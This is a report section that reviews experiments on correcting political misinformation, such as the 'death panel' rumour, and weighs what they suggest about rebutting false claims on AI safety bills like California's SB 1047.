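In August 2009, former Alaska governor Sarah Palin wrote that President Obama's health care plan would create a "death panel" of officials who would decide whether elderly and disabled people deserved care. No bill in Congress contained such a panel. The House bill would have paid doctors for voluntary conversations with patients about end-of-life care. Palin's statement was a misrepresentation by the standard this report applies to AI bills. Within a week of Palin's statement, 86 percent of Americans had heard the claim and 30 percent believed it.

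Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel (2013), in *The Hazards of Correcting Myths about Health Care Reform*, tested whether a news report could correct Palin's claim about health care reform. In March 2011, they showed 948 members of an online panel a realistic article about the claim. A randomly chosen group saw an extra paragraph at the end. It said that non-partisan experts had concluded Palin was wrong, and it explained what the bill really did. Among those who didn't see that paragraph, 36 percent agreed with the claim.

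The correction's effect depended on what people thought of Palin and how much they knew about politics. It reduced belief in the claim among people who knew little about politics and felt neutral or warm toward her, and among knowledgeable people who disliked her. But knowledgeable people who liked her very much became more likely to believe the claim and to strongly oppose the law. Psychologists call this a backfire effect. One explanation is that people who follow politics closely can more easily think of reasons to reject a fact they don't like.

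This result worried people who write corrections, but it is based on few respondents. Only 19 percent of the sample, about 180 people, answered at least four of the five knowledge questions correctly. The backfire on belief appeared only among those who also rated Palin 79 or higher out of 100, and the average rating was 35. Few people can have met both conditions, so the finding relies on a statistical model that estimates their responses partly from everyone else's.

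Later research has mostly failed to find backfire effects. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by an average of at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while exposure to the false claims increased them by less than 0.07 points. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

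Those fact-checks covered many subjects besides legislation, so they are better evidence about corrections in general than about corrections of claims about a bill. Still, they make it unlikely that Wiener's public letters led many readers to reject the facts. The more likely problem is that few people read or remember a correction.

### Why it mattered who made the correction

Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested whether a correction's source affects how convincing it is. In May 2010, he randomly divided 1,701 American adults into five groups. One group read nothing. The others read a news story containing the rumour, either alone or followed by a correction. The basic correction quoted the American Medical Association and AARP, a large organisation for older people. A second version added the Republican senator John Isakson, and a third added the Democratic representative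 Earl Blumenauer instead.

Berinsky then asked respondents whether the law required elderly patients to discuss options including euthanasia with government officials. He focused on the 876 who had passed two tests of careful reading.

What respondents read | Rejected the rumour (everyone) | Rejected the rumour (careful readers) | Supported the law (careful readers)
---|---|---|---
Nothing | 50% | 57% | 51%
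Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 42%
Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 46%
Rumour and Republican correction | 58% | 69% | 48%
Rumour and Democratic correction | 54% | 60% | 37%

In the full sample, all three corrections worked better than the rumour alone, by 9 to 13 points. Among careful readers, Isakson's correction was the most effective for both Democrats and Republicans. Berinsky's explanation is that people expect a Democrat to defend a Democratic president's law. A Republican who does so gives up an argument that helps his own side, so listeners have more reason to think he believes what he says.

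The difference between the messengers is less certain than Berinsky's conclusion suggests. In the full sample, rejection of the rumour was only one point higher after Isakson's correction than after the non-partisan one. Among careful readers, it was nine points higher after Isakson's correction than after Blumenauer's, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance. Support for the law, however, was 48 percent after Isakson's correction and 37 percent after Blumenauer's, a statistically significant difference.

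Isakson called the claim "nuts", while Blumenauer called it a blatant lie. Berinsky later asked 1,354 other people to rate the two statements, and they considered them equally strong, no matter who had supposedly made them.

Isakson and Blumenauer had both helped to draft the provision, so Isakson was in one sense an interested party. He could still correct the rumour effectively because his party opposed the law. A bill's author therefore does not necessarily lack credibility, but correcting a rumour is harder for an author whom everyone expects to deny it.

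Like Blumenauer, Wiener was defending his own legislation against its opponents, so readers had little reason to be surprised when he called their claims false. His letters could still explain what the bill meant, but Berinsky's results suggest that someone who opposed it might have been more persuasive. The AI debate was divided more between the industry and its critics than between the parties, so a technology investor might have been the best person to deny the claim about jail.

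Timothy B. Lee criticized the bill but also pointed out that some opponents were relying on old versions of it. a16z conceded a point about perjury, but only deep in its letter to Wiener. The closest equivalent to Isakson's statement would have been a plain public statement from the firm that honest mistakes could not send anyone to jail.

Opponents of a bill rarely correct false claims about it. Berinsky examined 52 evening television news stories about death panels from 2009 to 2012. About 10 percent included a correction from a Republican, compared with 30 percent from a Democrat and 43 percent from a journalist. Politicians and companies usually have little to gain by defending a bill they want to defeat.

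### Whether repeating a claim strengthens it

A lawmaker who denies a claim usually has to repeat it, as Wiener did when he quoted Y Combinator's sentence about jail. Psychologists have found that familiar statements can feel truer than new ones. In one study that Berinsky describes, people read a leaflet of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. They could tell the myths from the facts immediately afterwards, but half an hour later they had begun to misremember some myths as facts.

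Berinsky tested this danger in a second experiment with 1,000 people in October 2010. Among those who read only the rumour, 48 percent rejected it, compared with 54 percent of those who read only Isakson's correction and an accurate description of the law, and 60 percent of those who read the rumour and the correction together. Repeating the rumour to deny it therefore did no immediate harm. It may even have made the correction more effective, although chance could explain the difference between the last two groups.

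Some respondents also answered questions that made them reread quotations of the rumour. Among people who had seen no correction, 42 percent of those who reread the rumour rejected it, compared with 54 percent of those who answered an unrelated question. The difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who had seen the correction, the gap was only four points and could well have been chance. Berinsky concluded that merely repeating a rumour increases its power, but his evidence is modest.

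He found better evidence that the effect of corrections fades. A week after the first experiment, he questioned 699 of the careful readers again. Among those who had read Isakson's correction, the share who rejected the rumour had fallen from 68 to 58 percent, almost the same as the 57 percent among those who had read nothing. In the second experiment, the benefit of adding a correction to the rumour shrank from 15 points to 8 within a month.

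These results support repeating a correction rather than staying silent to avoid spreading a claim that thousands of people have already heard. Wiener sent his letter about jail on July 1, eight weeks before the Assembly vote and almost three months before the veto. A reader who saw it only once may have forgotten it by then.

### What fact-checkers could add

Fact-checkers can also influence the people who make claims. Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites*, tested this on legislators in nine US states before the November 2012 election. They sent a randomly chosen group letters warning that a fact-checker might expose false statements, and that this could damage the legislators' reputations and chances of re-election. Legislators who got the letters were substantially less likely to receive a negative rating from a fact-checker or to have their accuracy questioned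 in public. But such criticism was rare overall, so the difference depends on a small number of cases.

The warning worked by reminding politicians of the voters, which limits its effect on claims about AI bills. Unlike Representatives Lofgren and Khanna, Y Combinator and a16z did not have to seek re-election, though a firm might still worry about its reputation with founders or reporters. The experiment did not test whether a fact-checker's attention would make a trade association or a super PAC more careful.

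No established fact-checking organisation appears to have rated the main disputed claims about SB 1047. The jail claim would have been a good candidate because the bill's text plainly contradicted it.

Brookings analyzed the misrepresentations and urged Newsom to base his decision on the bill's actual text and likely consequences. But it published the analysis only two days before the veto. By then, the claim about jail was three months old, and Wiener had already removed the oath that inspired it.

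Nyhan and colleagues tested a correction that was only one paragraph at the end of an ordinary news story, so reporters could have acted much sooner.

### How far the health care results apply to AI bills

No published experiment appears to have tested corrections of false claims about an AI bill. The contest for Bores's seat is no substitute for an experiment, because nobody randomly chose which voters saw the attacks and which saw his replies.

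The health care studies probably underestimate how well corrections about AI safety bills would work on the general public. By 2010, most Americans had heard about death panels and had strong feelings about Obama, while many Californians asked about SB 1047 seem to have had no settled opinion. AI safety also divides the parties less, so people have less reason to resist a correction out of party loyalty. In AIPI's 2026 survey, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation.

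But the main audience for most claims about SB 1047 was startup founders, legislators and the governor's staff, who knew more about the subject than the general public and often had a stake in it. Nyhan and colleagues found the most resistance to corrections among knowledgeable people with strong loyalties. Their result may not be reliable, and nobody has tested whether a financial interest has the same effect as admiration for a politician.

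Some of the disputed claims were also harder to correct than Palin's. She described a panel that did not exist in any bill, so a single paragraph could refute her. A paragraph could also refute the claims about jail for honest mistakes and licences for training. But an honest correction of the July argument about the shutdown clause would have had to say that the wording was ambiguous and that Wiener's reading was the better one. Nobody knows whether such a qualified correction persuades people or leaves them thinking that both sides have a point.

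Changing what someone believes about a bill may not change whether they support it. After reading Blumenauer's correction, careful readers were more likely to reject the rumour than people who had read only the rumour, but their support for the law was no higher. A founder who learned that SB 1047 could not send them to jail for an honest mistake might still have opposed it because of the fines.

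An experiment could answer several of these questions fairly cheaply. Researchers could show Y Combinator's sentence about jail to a few thousand people, including startup founders, and randomly add a correction from Wiener, an independent lawyer or an investor who opposed the bill. A control group would read only an accurate summary. The researchers could then ask everyone what the bill required and whether they supported it, and repeat the questions a month later.
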